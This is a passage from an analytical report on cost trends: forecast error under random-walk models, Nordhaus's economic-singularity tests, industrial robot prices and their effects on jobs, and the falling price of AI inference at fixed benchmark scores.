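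Researchers compare such rules by hindcasting. They take the data available at some past date, fit each rule to it, forecast the costs that followed and measure the error, then repeat this for other dates and technologies. Nagy and colleagues (2013) did this for 62 technologies. According to the results quoted in *Technological Parasitism* (2019), Wright's law forecast best, with Moore's law close behind, and errors grew in a regular way with the length of the forecast. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) compares forecasts made from short stretches of data. It found that both laws missed in the same direction and by a similar amount in the vast majority of cases, which helps explain the narrow margin. Switching from one law to the other therefore gives a forecaster little protection against a large error.

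### How far ahead a trend can be trusted

*How predictable is technological progress?* (Farmer and Lafond, 2015) derives how large such errors should be. It models the logarithm of a technology's cost as a random walk with drift, which changes each year by a constant amount, the drift, plus a random shock. The shocks are permanent, so if a shortage raises the cost one year, later changes start from that higher level. When applied to 53 technologies, the model predicted the spread of hindcasting errors well, even across very different products.

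Suppose someone estimates the drift from *m* years of data and forecasts *τ* years ahead. In the simplest version of the model, where one year's shock is unrelated to the next, the forecast goes wrong for two reasons:

- **Future shocks.** If each year's shock has variance *K*², then *τ* years of them add up to *τK*².
- **A misjudged drift.** The estimated drift contains the average of the past *m* shocks, which has variance *K*²/*m*. The forecaster applies that mistake to each of *τ* years, so its variance grows to *τ*²*K*²/*m*.

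Together they give:

error variance = *K*² × (*τ* + *τ*²/*m*)

For a five-year forecast based on 60 years of data, the bracket is 5 + 25/60, or about 5.4. Nearly all of that comes from future shocks, which more past data can't reduce. With 3 years of data, the bracket is 5 + 25/3, or about 13.3, and most of that comes from not knowing the drift. The typical error, the square root of the variance, is 57% larger with the shorter record.

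This still understates the problem, because the forecaster must also estimate *K* from the same few years. Doing so multiplies the variance by (*m* − 1)/(*m* − 3). With 60 years of data that adds under 4%. With 3 years the denominator is zero, and the variance has no finite value. One can still calculate a range, but it is enormous. Take a machine that costs $100 today, whose cost has fallen 1.49-fold a year with yearly shocks of around 20%:

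| Length of record | Central forecast for the cost in five years | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| 60 years | $14 | $5.40 to $35 |
| 3 years | $14 | $0.60 to $315 |

With only three years of data, the forecaster cannot rule out that the machine will triple in price. Quarterly figures help show how large the shocks are, but they barely improve the estimate of the drift, which depends on the total time covered. Epoch AI's chip series spans about three years, and the price series for AI models are also short. The 36% to 66% interval for chips describes how well a trend line fits those three years. If that trend were certain to continue, a dollar would buy between 4.7 and 12.6 times as much computing after five years, but the random-walk model allows a far wider range.

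Even these wide ranges assume that the drift never changes, and in Nordhaus's series it changed several times. In 1985, a forecaster with forty years of data would have seen prices fall about 1.44-fold a year on average and predicted that calculation would become 38 times cheaper by 1995. At the rate Nordhaus found for that decade, it became about 1,700 times cheaper. The forecast was wrong by a factor of 44, but with shocks of 20%, the model's 95% range would have reached only a factor of four either side of it. In 1995, a forecaster who extrapolated from the previous decade would have made the opposite mistake, predicting that calculation would become 1,700 times cheaper again over the next ten years. At the rate that followed, it became about 440 times cheaper.

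Governments therefore have good reason to prepare for a wide range of break-even dates, including early ones. A recent trend is a reasonable central forecast, but three years is too short a period to predict confidently that break-even will come early or late.

### Cheaper calculation and the whole economy

Calculation became trillions of times cheaper, but economic growth did not speed up to match. Nordhaus gave two reasons in a 2007 paper. First, as calculation got cheaper, people used the extra calculations for less and less valuable purposes. Second, computers were a small part of the economy. An input's contribution to growth is roughly its rate of improvement multiplied by its share of all capital. Computers, software and office equipment made up 0.1% of the US capital stock in 1945 and 2.3% in 2000.

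That share could still grow. Nordhaus (2021), in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, asked whether information technology was about to push economic growth sharply upwards, and counted growth above 20% a year as a singularity. In his model, the outcome depends on the elasticity of substitution between labour and information capital, such as computers and software. If the elasticity is below 1, weak links hold growth back, as in Jones and Tonetti's model. If it is above 1, information capital accounts for a growing share of production, and because it is also used to produce more information capital, growth keeps accelerating.

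In the 2017 draft of the paper, Nordhaus simulated an economy with an elasticity of 1.25 and capital that improves by 10% a year. Growth appears to change little for decades, then explodes after about 70 years. Workers' share of income shrinks towards zero, but their wages rise enormously because total income grows faster than their share shrinks. Wages don't collapse, as they do in Korinek and Suh's full-automation scenarios, because machines in Nordhaus's simulation remain imperfect substitutes for workers.

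He then looked for six signs of acceleration in US data, most of which ended between 2012 and 2015:

| Sign of acceleration | What Nordhaus found | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Capital substitutes easily for labour | Elasticity near 1, with no reliable way to tell which side | Ambiguous |
| Productivity growth is rising | It peaked in the 1950s and was 1% a year in 2000–2014 | Negative |
| Capital's share of income is rising | Up almost half a percentage point a year since 2000 | Positive |
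| Capital is growing ever faster relative to output | The ratio had fallen slowly since 1960 | Negative |
| Information capital is a rising share of all capital | Rising, though the share of computers had recently fallen | Positive |
| Statistics are missing a productivity boom | No broad speed-up in industries that use information technology | Negative |

Three tests were negative, one was ambiguous and two were weakly positive. Consumer spending data gave no support either. Across 89 categories since 1929, the goods whose prices fell fastest tended to take a slightly smaller share of people's budgets, which slowed overall growth by about 0.1 percentage points a year.

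The elasticity is the most important of these results and the least settled. Nordhaus's figure of about 1 is higher than the 0.3 to 0.7 that Jones and Tonetti cite. For information capital alone, he found evidence of a value above 1, though perhaps not for equipment since 2000. He also extrapolated the two positive trends and concluded that a singularity was about a century away or more. That date deserves little weight, because the projection for capital's share of income extends roughly 15 years of data over 85 years. Tests like these can show whether an acceleration has begun, but they are unreliable for predicting when one will begin.

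More recent data still show no clear acceleration. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* follows 12 indicators, including three of Nordhaus's. In July 2026 it rated six as neutral, four as mild evidence of a transformation and two as strong evidence, and found nothing decisive overall. Growth in output and productivity was within its usual range. The two strong indicators are capital's share of income and the share of software and research in business assets. Both were rising long before modern AI, but the scoring method counts a continued rise as evidence. The lab dropped Nordhaus's capital-to-output test because a heavily automated economy might get more output from each unit of capital, so one of his three negative results may not count against a singularity.

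An economy can grow at an ordinary rate while a particular skill loses its value. In the nineteenth century, employers paid a premium for "lightning calculators", people who could add several columns of figures at once. In 1909 the Burroughs company reported that a clerk with its adding machine could do nine minutes of adding in a minute and a half. Manufacturers had made about 8,200 calculating machines by 1900 and about 910,000 by 1920. The typical device of 1900–1939 did a calculation for about a fifth of what it cost by hand. That saving was tiny compared with what came after the Second World War, but it was enough to end the demand for lightning calculators.

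## What the price history of robots shows

Like most machines but unlike computers, an industrial robot has to act on physical objects, for example by gripping, welding or painting them. The standard definition of an industrial robot is an automatically controlled arm that moves along at least three axes and that users can reprogram for different jobs. Most data on robot prices and numbers come from the International Federation of Robotics, the industry's trade association, which collects figures from robot makers and national associations.

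### How far prices have fallen

From 1990 to 2005 the federation tracked robot list prices and published them as an index. *Tracking the Rise of Robots* (Jurkat, Klump and Schneider, 2021) reproduces the results. At fixed exchange rates, a robot's list price in 2005 was 53.5% of its 1990 level. Adjusted for better quality, it was 22.1%.

The best-known claim about robot prices is based on these data. It comes from *Robots at work* (Graetz and Michaels, 2018), a study of 17 countries. According to a summary of the same title by SNS, a Swedish research institute, the price of a robot halved between 1990 and 2005, and fell to about a fifth after adjustment for quality. The federation's six national series also average a fifth at current exchange rates.

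| Series | Period | Yearly factor by which price fell | Halving time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot list prices | 1990–2005 | 1.04 | 17 years |
| Robot list prices, adjusted for quality | 1990–2005 | 1.11 | 7 years |
| The same, first part | 1990–1999 | 1.15 | 5 years |
| The same, second part | 1999–2005 | 1.04 | 18 years |
| Average robot price, North America | 1990–2019 | 1.03 | 27 years |
| Calculation, Nordhaus's estimate | 1995–2006 | 1.84 | 14 months |

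The robot figures are in current dollars, while Nordhaus's are adjusted for inflation. US consumer prices rose by about half between 1990 and 2005, so the quality-adjusted fall in robot prices was nearer 1.14-fold a year in real terms. This barely narrows the gap between robots and calculation. A machine that costs ten times too much would take 23 years to break even at the quality-adjusted robot rate in the table, and under four years at the rate for calculation.

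### How good the price data are

The index uses list prices that five multinational manufacturers each reported for two models, so ten robots represent the whole market. List prices also leave out any discount a car maker gets for ordering hundreds of robots at once. The federation stopped producing the index after 2005 because it took too much work and raised problems with the federation's rules on sharing company data.

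Exchange rates also make the price trend harder to measure. About 90% of robot makers came from Europe and Japan, so a robot's dollar price moved with the dollar. At current exchange rates, unadjusted prices fell 59% in the US and 42% in Italy.

The quality adjustment matters most, because it turns a halving in price into a fall of nearly four fifths. The federation divided a robot into a control unit, weighted at 20%, and two groups of mechanical parts, weighted at 40% each. It treated one group, which includes casings and steel structures, as unchanging. For the other, which includes arms, drives and sensors, it tracked how much a robot can carry, its reach, its speed and how accurately it repeats a movement, and assumed that cost rises in proportion to improvements in these. For the control unit it used the official US price index for computers, so some of the measured fall in robot prices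 is the fall in computer prices counted a second time.

The adjustment also treats every improvement as worth paying for. If a robot arm moves twice as fast but has to wait for the conveyor belt, its owner gets no more work from it. An employer comparing a robot with a human welder would have seen the cost of the work fall between 1.04-fold and 1.11-fold a year, depending on how much of the extra speed and precision the job could use.

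The slowdown after 1999 may not be real either, because the federation joined two surveys, one that it ran up to 1999 and another that it ran from 2001.

Average prices, which are total sales divided by the number of robots sold, cover a longer period. In North America the average fell from $112,000 in 1990 to $53,000 in 2019. But this measure counts a small arm for packing chocolates and a large one for lifting car doors as one robot each, and buyers have been choosing more small ones. The German average rose from $47,000 in 2001 to $85,000 in 2009, then fell to $50,000 in 2019. In Italy it rose from $103,000 in 1990 to $173,000 in 2008. Robots did not get worse in those years, so the swings must come largely from exchange rates and from which robots people bought.

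The federation's *Top 5 Global Robotics Trends 2026* (2026) puts the value of the world's yearly robot installations at a record $16.7 billion. Dividing that by the 542,000 robots that factories installed in 2024 gives a rough average of about $31,000 each. The average in China was already $32,000 in 2019, and China now buys more than half of all robots, so the low world average partly reflects China's growing share of the market.

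### The robot is a third of the bill

Before a robot arm can do useful work, it needs a gripper or welding torch, fixtures that hold each part in exactly the right place, and fences or sensors that stop it from hitting people. An engineering firm, called an integrator, also has to connect it to the other machines and program its movements, and the production line may have to stop while this happens. The federation estimates that the robot makes up only about a third of the cost of the whole system.

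At the 2019 North American average of $52,800 for the robot, the whole system would cost about $158,400. The federation assumes that a robot works for twelve years. Suppose that maintenance, stoppages and a technician's time cost another $15,000 a year, and ignore interest:

| Item | Purchase cost | Cost per year over 12 years |
|---|---|---|
| Robot | $52,800 | $4,400 |
| Rest of the system | $105,600 | $8,800 |
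| Upkeep and stoppages (assumed) | – | $15,000 |
| Total | $158,400 | $28,200 |

If the robot were free, the yearly cost would fall by only 16%, to $23,800.

If the factory changes its product every four years and has to redo everything except the robot each time, the rest of the system costs $26,400 a year and the total rises to $45,800. A free robot would then save less than 10%. This is one reason car makers, who build the same model in huge numbers for years, bought robots early, while a workshop that makes fifty of one part and then thirty of another often still uses people.

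The cost of automating with robots has therefore probably fallen more slowly than the price of robots, but nobody can say by how much. The robot's one-third share of the cost at a single date doesn't show a trend. If the robot also made up a third of the cost in 1990, the other costs have fallen as fast as robot prices, but if it made up half, they have hardly fallen. The federation's data include no index of integration costs comparable to its price index, although these costs make up most of the total.

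### How fast robots are spreading

Factories installed just over 600,000 robots in 2025, 11% more than in 2024, according to the federation's *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* (2026). The number in operation rose 9% to 5 million. At that pace it doubles every eight years. For most countries, the federation estimates this number by adding up the last twelve years of installations rather than counting working machines.

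All of the growth in 2025 came from China, which installed 354,000 robots, a rise of 20%. Subtracting China from the world total leaves about 247,000 for other countries, the same as in 2024. Installations rose in the US, India and Brazil but fell in Japan, Germany and Italy. The world total had also been flat before 2025. The federation's *World Robotics 2025 report* (2025) put 2024 installations 2% below their peak two years earlier.

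The usual measure of how far robots have spread is density, the number of robots per 10,000 manufacturing employees. The federation's *Robot Density Highest in South Korea, Singapore and Germany* (2026) gives these figures for 2025:

| Place | Robots per 10,000 manufacturing employees | Employees per robot |
|---|---|---|
| South Korea | 1,066 | 9 |
| Germany | 469 | 21 |
| Japan | 452 | 22 |
| United States | 323 | 31 |
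| China | 193 | 52 |
| World | 152 | 66 |

Robot density depends as much on employment statistics as on the number of robots, and those statistics can change substantially. Evertiq's *Global robot density in factories have doubled in seven years* reported a 2023 density of 470 for China, ahead of Germany. A year later, the federation's *Robot Density Surges in Europe, Asia, and Americas* (2026) used updated Chinese labour data and put the country at 166, even though its density had grown by 17% during the year. South Korea's published density fell from 1,220 to 1,066 between the last two reports. A trend fitted to the published figures will be misleading unless the employment data behind them are checked first.

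The American series looks steadier, rising from 295 in 2023 to 307 in 2024 and 323 in 2025. At that rate it would double in about 15 years. The federation, a trade association with little reason to forecast too low, expects 806,000 installations worldwide in 2029, which means growth of under 8% a year.

### What robots did to jobs

Slow price falls can still hurt workers. In *Robots and Jobs*, Acemoglu and Restrepo (2020) compared 722 US commuting zones, areas where most people both live and work. They predicted each zone's exposure to robots from its existing industries and how quickly those industries were adopting robots. They used adoption in the same industries in Europe to separate the effect of better robots from local American conditions. They also checked that the most exposed zones were not already following different trends before 1990.

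One more robot per 1,000 workers lowered the share of people in work by 0.2 percentage points and wages by 0.42%. MIT News puts this at about 3.3 jobs lost nationally for each robot added between 1990 and 2007, and MIT Sloan puts the total at about 400,000 jobs. This total was around 0.3% of US employment, spread over 17 years, but the losses were larger in the places that installed the robots.

Graetz and Michaels found milder effects when they compared industries across 17 countries from 1993 to 2007, drawing on the fact that some industries had more tasks that robots do well. Robots added about 0.37 percentage points to annual labour productivity growth and lowered the prices of the industries' products. They had no significant effect on total employment, though low-skilled workers' share of employment fell.

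The productivity estimate depends on which industries are in the sample. Bekhtiar, Bittschi and Sellner (2021) repeated the analysis with only manufacturing and mining, since industries that hardly use robots may differ from the others in ways unrelated to robots. The estimated effect on productivity halved, and the effect on prices was no longer statistically significant.

Dauth and colleagues studied Germany using a design close to the American one. Their study covered 402 local labour markets from 1994 to 2014, according to the survey by Jurkat and colleagues. Robots reduced employment in manufacturing, but new jobs in services made up for the loss. Workers already in the factories mostly stayed with their employers, often in new tasks. The burden fell mainly on young people, who found fewer factory jobs available.

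Part of the disagreement comes from what each study compares. Suppose a car plant replaces 300 welders with robots, cuts its prices and then hires 300 people to build more cars. A study of industries finds no change in employment, regardless of what happened to the welders. If the plant never hires again, a study of local areas also counts the jobs lost at shops that close because former welders spend less. The studies also count robots differently. Graetz and Michaels assumed that a robot loses 10% of its value each year, while the other two studies used the federation's estimate, which assumes that a robot works at full strength for twelve years and is then retired.

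The US and German studies used very similar methods, so method cannot explain the gap between the two countries. The number of robots cannot explain it either, because Germany has more of them per worker. A more likely explanation is that German firms kept their existing workers and hired fewer new ones. Cutting staff this way takes time. If 3% of a plant's staff retire or leave each year and are not replaced, it can shrink by a quarter in about nine years without dismissing anyone. To shrink that much in one year, it would have to make most of the cuts through dismissals. The German record is good evidence that workers can adjust when the price of robots halves every seven years or more slowly, but we can't infer from it how they would cope with a much faster fall.

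### Humanoids and better AI

Humanoid robots are meant to avoid the two thirds of the cost that isn't the robot itself. A robot that can use the same doors, shelves and tools as a worker should need fewer custom fixtures, and one that learns a task from a demonstration should need less programming.

Announced prices don't show whether humanoid robots will make automation cheaper. In October 2024 Elon Musk said that Tesla's humanoid, Optimus, should eventually cost $20,000 to $30,000, a target that assumed mass production. The Chinese company Unitree had already started selling its G1 humanoid that year, from $16,000, but the G1 is only about 1.3 metres tall and can't lift much. Even at Musk's target price, a humanoid would not be much cheaper than an ordinary robot arm, which already costs about $31,000 on average, so the saving would have to come from cheaper integration.

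That saving could be large. The factory that changes its product every four years pays $45,800 a year for its robot system. A $25,000 humanoid that lasted four years, needed no integration and had the same $15,000 in yearly upkeep would cost $21,250 a year, less than half as much. But if it worked at half the arm's speed, the factory would need two, which would cost $42,500 a year and eliminate nearly all of the saving.

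Speed and reliability therefore matter more than the purchase price. In its January 2026 list of trends, the International Federation of Robotics wrote that companies were moving humanoids from prototypes into real use. To compete with conventional automation, the humanoids still had to match its cycle time (how long each repetition of a job takes), energy use and maintenance cost. They also needed human-level dexterity and productivity to fill in for people.

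Small failure rates are expensive in a factory. A robot that repeats a one-minute job does it 480 times in an eight-hour shift. If it succeeds 99% of the time, it fails about five times a shift. If someone needs ten minutes to clear up each failure, the line loses a tenth of the shift. A video of a humanoid doing the job once, or even fifty times in a row, can't show whether the robot is reliable enough for factory work.

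Simpler mobile robots are already spreading faster than factory arms. Companies bought almost 250,000 professional service robots in 2025, 24% more than the year before, according to the federation's *Press Releases* (2026). The largest group, 117,000 robots, moved goods around warehouses, hospitals and similar places. Most of these machines do one kind of job, so their sales are evidence of demand for robots outside the production line, but weak evidence about general-purpose robots.

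Better AI can also make ordinary robot arms cheaper to use. The federation says easier programming and integration are already making robots cheaper to deploy, though it gives no figure and its members sell robots. With a camera and good software, an arm can pick parts out of a bin, so the factory no longer needs a device that presents each part at the same angle. In the four-year example, halving the cost of everything except the robot and its upkeep would cut the yearly total by 29%, from $45,800 to $32,600. That is three times what a free robot would save, and it would matter most to the small workshops that still do the work by hand.

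But software can't remove all of these costs. The factory still has to buy grippers, wiring and safety equipment, and motors and gears still wear out. If AI made the programming free, the system's price would depend on the remaining costs, which would fall only as fast as machinery prices do. So far, there is no sign of cheaper integration in robot installations outside China, which did not grow in 2025. That is weak evidence, because car makers' investment cycles and trade policy also affect robot orders, and firms may take years to respond to cheaper integration.

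## How fast AI is getting cheaper

Inference, the computing that runs a trained AI model, has been getting cheaper much faster than robots or chips. Every robot needs motors, gears and steel, which get cheaper slowly, but a text-only model needs none of them, and its user pays for inference instead. Estimates of how fast inference is getting cheaper range from 1.7-fold to 900-fold a year, mainly because researchers have priced different things.

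### Why price per token misleads

AI companies charge by the token, a fragment of text that is often a short word, and their list prices have fallen sharply. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026) puts the median price of a million tokens at about $30 in early 2023 and under $0.50 in early 2026. Prices have also fallen for a fixed level of performance. According to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Stop Competing on Smarts and Start Competing on Price*, a model as good as GPT-3.5, which powered the first ChatGPT, cost $20 per million tokens in November 2022 and 7 cents in October 2024.

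But some models use more tokens than others to do the same task. Reasoning models, which became common from late 2024, write out intermediate steps before they answer, and users pay for those steps too. Suppose one model costs $1 per million tokens and uses 50,000 tokens to answer a question, while another costs $5 per million and uses 2,000. The first answer costs 5 cents and the second costs 1 cent. Nous Research's *Measuring Thinking Efficiency in Reasoning Models* found that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, tend to use more tokens than proprietary models on similar tasks. Their low token prices therefore exaggerate how much a buyer saves.

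Tracking token prices alone can also miss a saving, because a newer model may cost more per token but need far fewer tokens for the same work. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) compares two models that each solved about 27% of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens in April 2025, and GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million that December. The total cost fell roughly threefold, even though each token cost nearly three times as much.

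The number of tokens is even harder to predict with AI agents. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2026) explains that an agent re-reads the whole record of its work before each new action, so most of its cost comes from reading. If each step adds 1,000 tokens to the record, an agent reads 55,000 tokens over 10 steps and about 5 million, or 92 times as many, over 100 steps. Sellers usually give a large discount on text that the model has already processed, which reduces the effect on cost. The lab also found that agents can't predict their own token use.

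Recent studies avoid these problems by pricing a whole task at a fixed level of performance. Researchers run a model on a benchmark, a standard set of test questions, and multiply all the tokens it used by their prices. The cost can differ a lot between similarly capable models. The investor Tunguz cites two models that scored within a point of each other on a broad index of AI ability, which cost $3,357 to run on GPT-5.5 and $4,685 on Claude Opus 4.8.

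### The cheapest model at each score

Luke Emberson and David Roodman of Epoch AI applied this method in *The Plunging Price of Thought*, a report from September 2026. For each score on a benchmark, they tracked the lowest price at which any available model could reach it. They used five benchmarks with data from 2023 onwards, which Pplware's *Nem a eletricidade, nem as baterias* lists:

- **OTIS Mock AIME**, a mathematics competition for school students
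- **FrontierMath**, without its hardest tier
- **GPQA Diamond**, multiple-choice questions in physics, chemistry and biology at PhD level
- **Chess Puzzles**
- **Mystery Game Puzzles**

Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, summarise the results. On average, the price of a given score fell by 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. The pace differed between subjects, and it differed even more with how long ago AI had first reached the score:

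| | Fall per quarter | Yearly factor | Halving time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 47% | 13 | 3.2 months |
| Games | 39–43% | 7–10 | 3.7–4.2 months |
| Mathematics | 50–52% | 16–19 | 2.8–3 months |
| When AI first reaches a score | 66% | 75 | 1.9 months |
| Two years later | 32% | 4.7 | 5.4 months |

Their best-known example is a score of 75% on GPQA Diamond, on a scale where random guessing scores zero. With four options per question, that means answering 81.25% of questions correctly. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could reach this score for about $0.30 a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna reached it for $0.0004 a question, a 725-fold fall. That is about 80-fold a year, far above the average of 13-fold, which would have lowered the price only 47-fold in the same time.

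Emberson and Roodman compare AI with four older technologies:

| Technology | Period | Yearly factor by which price fell | Halving time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Household electricity, US | 1892–1973 | 1.05 | 14 years |
| Lithium-ion batteries | 1991–2024 | 1.16 | 4.7 years |
| Computing | 1940–2001 | 1.51 | 20 months |
| DNA sequencing | 2001–2025 | 1.84 | 14 months |
| AI at a fixed score | 2023–2026 | 13 | 3.2 months |

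Roodman and Bye describe the cost of AI as falling four times faster than the cost of DNA sequencing, meaning that it halves in about a quarter of the time.

The comparison somewhat overstates AI's lead. It compares three years of AI prices with averages over 24 to 81 years for the other technologies, and in some decades computing prices fell much faster than their long-run average. Tom's Hardware's *The price of AI is crashing* adds that the computing series stops in 2001, and that the AI figures before 2023 rest partly on extrapolation. Emberson and Roodman themselves note that the older series track market prices of fairly uniform products, while AI is a changing mix of services. A fairer comparison might be with Grötschel's optimisation problem, which computers solved twice as fast every 7 months, partly because of better algorithms. AI's price still halves about twice as quickly.

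### How the fall slows with age

The slowdown matters more for forecasting automation than the comparison with electricity does. If AI has just become able to do a task at a hundred times what a person costs, and the quarterly decline in its cost slows steadily from 66% to 32% over two years, it will cost the same as a person after about 16 months. If AI has been able to do another task for two years and still costs a hundred times as much as a person, reaching the same cost will take three years at 32% a quarter, and longer if the decline keeps slowing.

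Extrapolating the initial pace would therefore greatly overestimate the fall in price. At 75-fold a year, the price would fall about 5,600-fold over two years, but with the slowdown it falls about 350-fold.

Emberson and Roodman suggest that the first company to reach a new level can charge a premium for a short time, until competitors catch up. They did not test this explanation. They found the slowdown in three of the five benchmarks, so it may not occur for every kind of task. Three years of data is also too little to show what happens to prices after the second year.

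### What makes AI cheaper

Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Progress*, measured a slower fall and tried to separate its causes. They recovered old token prices from archived web pages, taking the cheapest provider of each model between April 2024 and November 2025. They multiplied these prices by the number of tokens each model had used on a benchmark. Then they fitted this equation:

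log(price of running the benchmark) = *a* + *b* × (rescaled score) + *c* × (time in years) + error

The coefficient *c* measures how the price changes over a year for models with the same score. On GPQA Diamond it was about −1.67, which means the price fell 5.3-fold a year (*e*^1.67 ≈ 5.3). The rescaling accounts for high scores being harder to improve, so a rise from 90% to 95% counts about as much as one from 50% to 68%.

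Their main results leave out any model that an earlier one had already beaten on both score and price:

| Benchmark | Yearly factor by which price fell | 90% interval | Open-weight models only |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 5.3 | 2.4–11.5 | 4.6 |
| OTIS Mock AIME | 11.7 | 5.3–25.9 | 4.7 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 4.7 | 0.7–32.2 | Too few models |

Gundlach and colleagues summarise this as a 5- to 10-fold fall in price each year. SWE-bench Verified, which asks models to fix faults in real software, is the closest of the three to paid work, but its result, based on 13 data points, is the least certain. The interval runs from a moderate price increase (a factor below 1) to a 32-fold fall.

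To separate the causes, Gundlach and colleagues used open-weight models. Any company with suitable chips can sell access to these, so competition should keep their price close to the cost of running them. If so, their price falls because the technology improves, and shrinking profit margins play little part. On GPQA Diamond, the calculation has three steps:

1. The price of open-weight models fell 4.6-fold a year.
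2. Chips accounted for a factor of 1.43, since a fixed amount of computing became 30% cheaper each year. Dividing 4.6 by 1.43 leaves 3.2, which Gundlach and colleagues attribute to better algorithms.
3. The price of all models fell 5.3-fold. Dividing that by 4.6 gives 1.15, which they attribute to competition.

On the mathematics benchmark, algorithms again contributed a factor of about 3.3, but competition contributed 2.5. "Algorithms" here covers every improvement other than hardware, including better training data. One important method is distillation, which means training a small, cheap model to imitate the answers of a large one.

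Competition can lower prices only until they reach cost, so its contribution to the decline must eventually end. Without that contribution, the price of achieving a given mathematics score would fall 4.7-fold a year instead of 11.7-fold. Chips improve steadily but slowly, so most of any future decline would have to come from better algorithms.

The estimate for algorithms also depends heavily on which models are included. It uses only open-weight models that offered a better score or a lower price than earlier ones. Across all open-weight models, the price of a given GPQA Diamond score fell only 1.2-fold a year, and cheaper chips alone could explain more than that. The narrower sample is the right one for measuring the lowest available price, because buyers can ignore worse models, but it does not describe the typical model.

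Gundlach and colleagues also found that the price of achieving high scores falls much faster than the price of achieving low ones. On GPQA Diamond, it fell 31-fold a year in the top range of scores and 1.7-fold in the bottom range. This fits the slowdown that Emberson and Roodman found, because AI reached the low scores first, though the studies used different methods.

### Why the estimates differ so much

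In 2025, Epoch AI published a much wider range, with the price of matching an older model's score falling 9- to 900-fold a year, depending on the benchmark and the score. Matching GPT-4 on PhD-level science questions became 40 times cheaper each year. These figures used the price per token, so they didn't count the extra tokens that reasoning models generate. Epoch AI later called them less than ideal evidence, partly because models that had trained on the test questions could distort them unusually easily.

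The highest rates also came from very short periods. One series tracks the price of matching GPT-4o on the science questions, using four models released between May and December 2024. Their prices fell from $7.50 to $0.12 per million tokens. A trend line through these points gives a rate of roughly 900-fold a year, but prices would fall that much only if the exceptional pace of those seven months lasted a full year.

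At the other extreme, Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, found that prices fell only 1.7-fold a year between January 2025 and July 2026 (95% interval 1.1 to 2.4). Zhu used a hedonic index, which economists also apply to computers and cars. It estimates how price depends on quality across the products on sale, then calculates how the price of constant quality has changed. The index covers the whole market, including expensive models, while Emberson and Roodman followed only the cheapest model at each score. Zhu also measured price per token, so the index misses savings from models that need fewer tokens to finish a task.

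Zhu's estimate is close to what some companies report. IDC (2026), a market research firm, cites data from a financial technology company showing that the average price of a token fell by about half in a year. That average isn't adjusted for quality. If customers moved to better models during the year, the price for a given level of quality fell by more than half.

| Estimate | What it prices | Yearly factor by which price fell | Time to close a tenfold cost gap |
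|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, 2025 | A token from the cheapest model at a given score | 9–900 | 4–13 months |
| Roodman and Bye | A test question, using the cheapest model at a given score | 13 | 11 months |
| Gundlach and colleagues | A benchmark run at a given score | 5–10 | 12–17 months |
| IDC | The average token that customers bought | 2 | 3.3 years |
| Zhu | A token of constant quality across the market | 1.7 | 4.5 years |

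An employer who keeps looking for the cheapest adequate model should expect a price drop roughly in the 5- to 13-fold range, while one who buys a typical model at a typical price should expect a much slower fall. Zhu also tried to price completed tasks, but the data were insufficient to show whether their quality-adjusted price fell.

### The best model costs more each year

The price of the highest benchmark score has risen, even as the price of any given score has fallen. Gundlach and colleagues found that running the best available model on a benchmark became 3 to 18 times more expensive each year. The range is rough because there are only five to seven data points for record-setting models on each benchmark, but the direction is clear. In late 2024, OpenAI spent about $3,000 per task to set a record on ARC-AGI, a benchmark of visual puzzles.

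*Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence*, a talk, describes how the best models are often larger and how reasoning models usually do better the longer they run. A company can therefore reach a record score partly by spending more on each answer. When Gundlach and colleagues held the cost of running the test constant, scores on GPQA Diamond improved only about half as fast. Holding cost constant made much less difference on the mathematics and software benchmarks.

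A simple example shows how both trends can hold at once. Suppose the best model today costs $1 per question. The price of any given level of performance falls tenfold each year, and each year's new best model costs five times as much as the previous one did when it was new:

| Level of performance | Today | In one year | In two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today's best | $1 | $0.10 | $0.01 |
| Best in one year | Unavailable | $5 | $0.50 |
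| Best in two years | Unavailable | Unavailable | $25 |

The cost of a task that needs only today's best performance falls a hundredfold in two years, but a firm that always buys the best model pays 25 times as much as it does now. By then, the newest model costs 50 times as much as one that matches today's best, because it needs 50 times the computing.

The cost of automating an existing task follows one row of this table from left to right, since the task usually doesn't get harder. But a task that no model could do before is expensive to automate at first. The philosopher Toby Ord argues that this high cost will persist because recent training methods improve models mainly by teaching them to make good use of longer answers, which the user pays for every time. A company can spread the cost of training over all its customers, but not the cost of inference.

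Epoch AI replied that the high price is real but temporary. If it cost $50,000 for an AI to build a web interface for a complex economic model, a tenfold yearly fall would bring that to $5,000 after one year and $500 after two. Epoch AI also concedes that a very small model may be unable to act as a capable general agent, however well a company trains it. If so, the cost of work that needs such an agent would fall more slowly once models had shrunk to the minimum size. Most further savings would then have to come from cheaper chips and more efficient ways of running the model.

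### Training to the test

Companies can train models specifically to do well on popular benchmarks, which makes a cheap model look more capable than it is. Emberson and Roodman acknowledge this risk and add that a good score isn't the same as useful work. Epoch AI, replying to Ord, says that heavily distilled models are more brittle and do disproportionately well on benchmarks.

An index can rank models reliably without reliably measuring how fast prices are falling. Removing six benchmarks that may have leaked into training data barely changed the model rankings in Zhu's index. But under two of the statistical methods, it lowered the estimated yearly decline in log price by 0.40 to 0.51, and the main estimate was only 0.51.

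Still, Hindustan Times' *AI gets cheaper, but human thought remains priceless* is probably right that training to the test can't explain the whole fall in Epoch AI's figures. Even if GPT-5.6 Luna's score were so inflated that a buyer needed a model ten times as expensive to match o3's real ability, the 725-fold fall would shrink to about 73-fold, which is still 17-fold a year. And if companies had trained to the test equally hard in 2023 and 2026, every price would be too low but the trend would be about right.

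### Prices below cost

AI companies have lost a great deal of investors' money, so some of the fall in prices may be a subsidy. The economist Nils Lehr, co-author of *Optimal Gradualism*, raised this objection in a comment on Roodman and Bye's article and suggested that the price curve would be much flatter if it included the losses. Tunguz (2026) notes in *The Unsustainable Subsidy* that list prices for the leading companies' best models fell and then rose again.

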